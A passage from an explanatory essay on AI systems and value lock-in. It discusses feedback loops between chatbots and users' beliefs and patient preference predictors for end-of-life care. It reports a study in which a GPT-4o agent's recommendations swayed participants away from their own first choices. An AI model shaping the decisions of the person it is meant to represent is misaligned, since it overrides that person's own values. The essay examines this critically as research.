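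Let a be the weight the system gives each person's belief and b the weight each person gives the system's, where 1 means treating the other's belief as equal to one's own. The group eventually finds the right answer if 100 × a × b is at most 1, but settles on a wrong one with growing confidence if it is greater. Both weights need only be slightly above 0.1 for this lock-in to occur, though people may trust a source less when it speaks for a larger crowd.

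This complicates the case for faster updating. In the DeepMind model, an assistant that learns more quickly from its user does less harm, but in this one, a system that gives more weight to its users' beliefs makes lock-in easier. Weight and speed are different, but a developer who tried to reduce a lag by training harder on recent feedback could increase both. This kind of lock-in can also occur without an objective that favours people's initial values, such as the one Carroll and colleagues analysed.

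The team also ran simulations in which 100 copies of a small language model, GPT-4.1 Nano, played people with opinions taken from an online debating forum. The four topics included whether population decline is good for future generations. In each round, another copy summarised everyone's opinions, and the 100 then revised theirs. On all four topics, opinions converged near one end of the scale. But the researchers had told the copies to trust the summariser and had given them no new evidence. Language models may also converge more readily than people do.

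Qiu and colleagues measured the variety of moral, political and religious concepts in users' messages across more than 800,000 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT's models over a year. If the loop operates, variety should decline, and the decline should steepen when a version trained on newer human data replaces an older one. Variety fell among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5. On the main measure, the trend turned downwards at all three replacements the team could study, but results on the other measures were less consistent. Among the heaviest users, variety declined on all six measures, and two of the declines were statistically significant.

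The researchers regard this as early evidence and don't know why the drops occurred. Variety of concepts is also a poor measure of values. People who start using a chatbot mainly for office work may write about fewer moral questions without changing their minds about any of them, and a society whose values had stopped changing could still argue about as many subjects as before. The team recommends randomised experiments, which companies with their own chatbots are best placed to run.

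### Patients who can no longer correct the record

Unlike Hanna, a patient in a coma or with advanced dementia can't tell an assistant that its record is out of date. Doctors often ask relatives to make a substituted judgment, which means choosing what the patient would have chosen. According to *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025), even close relatives are rarely right more than 68% of the time.

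*From inferring preferences to enabling choice* recounts a proposal by the bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler to survey large numbers of people and predict a patient's wishes from traits such as age, education and religion. Critics objected that decisions should reflect the patient's own values, not those of similar people. In *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (2024), Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, including Rid and Wendler, therefore proposed training a language model on material from the individual patient, such as emails, social media posts, medical records and interviews.

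Such a model could lag behind its user's values in a way that nobody can later correct. If Hanna had a serious accident in July, her emails would contain years of deadlines and hopes of promotion, but not the talk with her friend, which neither of them wrote down. In Pettigrew's terms, a model trained only on her past gives no weight to her future selves.

*The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026) answers several objections about changed values. Bishop argues that static data can't anticipate a spiritual insight or the influence of a family's love. Herington and Kluger point out that patients often predict their own future preferences badly. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which most patients' preferences about end-of-life care were stable, but about 30% of patients changed theirs unpredictably.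 It also distinguishes between predicting what a person now prefers for a future illness and predicting what that person would prefer once ill.

Earp and colleagues reply that relatives also rely on old memories, and that an advance directive (written instructions for future care) may be many years old. A model could include what the patient wrote last month. They want the model to inform relatives and doctors, who would remain responsible for the decision. These are good reasons to compare the model with real alternatives rather than with perfect knowledge.

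Their main answer is that the model should predict the values a patient held when last able to decide. By that standard, a record that stops at the loss of capacity isn't out of date. But they also think doctors should ask about an incapacitated patient's present attitudes, which may deserve consideration in their own right. Suppose a man always dreaded dependence on others and now, with dementia, seems content in a nursing home. Describing his former dread more accurately would not settle how much his present contentment should count.

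The aim also makes the model hard to test. Earp and colleagues want it to find treatment that fits a patient's deeper values, even if the patient would have chosen otherwise. They don't think a patient's morbid fear of needles should lead doctors to withhold a drip. This resembles Taylor's point that a person's strongest desire can conflict with the standards they hold. Yet researchers usually test predictors against the choices people say they would make, and those choices may reflect the fear.

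The first working prototype came from a group that included Starke and Jox, who had criticised the idea of a personalised language model. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether each would want resuscitation if their heart stopped. Instead of a language model, the group trained three versions of other machine-learning models, using demographic data, information likely to be in medical records, and richer personal data. All three predicted people's preferences more accurately than their partners did, with an accuracy of up to 70.6%. The test used what people said while they could still speak for themselves, so it doesn't show whether a prediction would still be right after someone changed their mind.

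Earp and colleagues hope for much better results from long interviews. They cite a project by researchers at Stanford and Google DeepMind that simulated 1,052 people from two-hour interviews and scored about 85%, and they write that 85% accuracy would be much better than most relatives achieve. But the score is relative to how consistently people repeated their own answers two weeks later. If people repeated 80% of their answers, a simulation with this score would match only 68% of their answers, which is about what relatives manage. Simulations and relatives should also be compared on the same questions, and the interview project asked about social attitudes rather than medical treatment.

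A small experiment shows how a predictor can influence the person it is supposed to represent. In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*, Sim, Quek and colleagues (2025) asked 15 people in Singapore aged 40 or over to train an agent that ran on GPT-4o. Participants described their goals and how much pain or expense they would accept for a longer life, then worked through five scenarios, from a treatable infection to the last weeks of a terminal illness. In each, they first decided whether they would want resuscitation, then saw the agent's recommendation and its reasons.

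Participants said they agreed with the agent in 65 of 75 decisions (86.7%), but it had matched their own first choice in only 56 of the 75 (75%). In the other nine cases of agreement, the agent recommended the opposite of what they had just chosen, and they changed their minds. The higher figure therefore combines prediction with influence. The agent's reasons may have helped some participants see what they cared about, but people in the choice-blindness experiments also argued for answers they had never given.

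Nine of the 15 participants also revised at least one of their stated preferences between scenarios, so a record of their preferences made at the start of the workshop would have been out of date by the end. What they enjoyed in daily life stayed fairly stable, while their goals for care and their tolerance of pain and cost changed more. One person lowered both tolerances from 5 out of 10 to 1 after a scenario about long-term nursing care.

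Ballantyne and Style, two other respondents to the original proposal, suggest using a predictor earlier, to draft an advance directive that people can correct while they still have capacity. This would give Hanna a chance to strike out "ambitious" before anyone relied on it. A persuasive draft could change her answers, so she should write down her own choices first, as the participants in Singapore did. Her doctors could then keep both versions, with dates and her reasons for any change.
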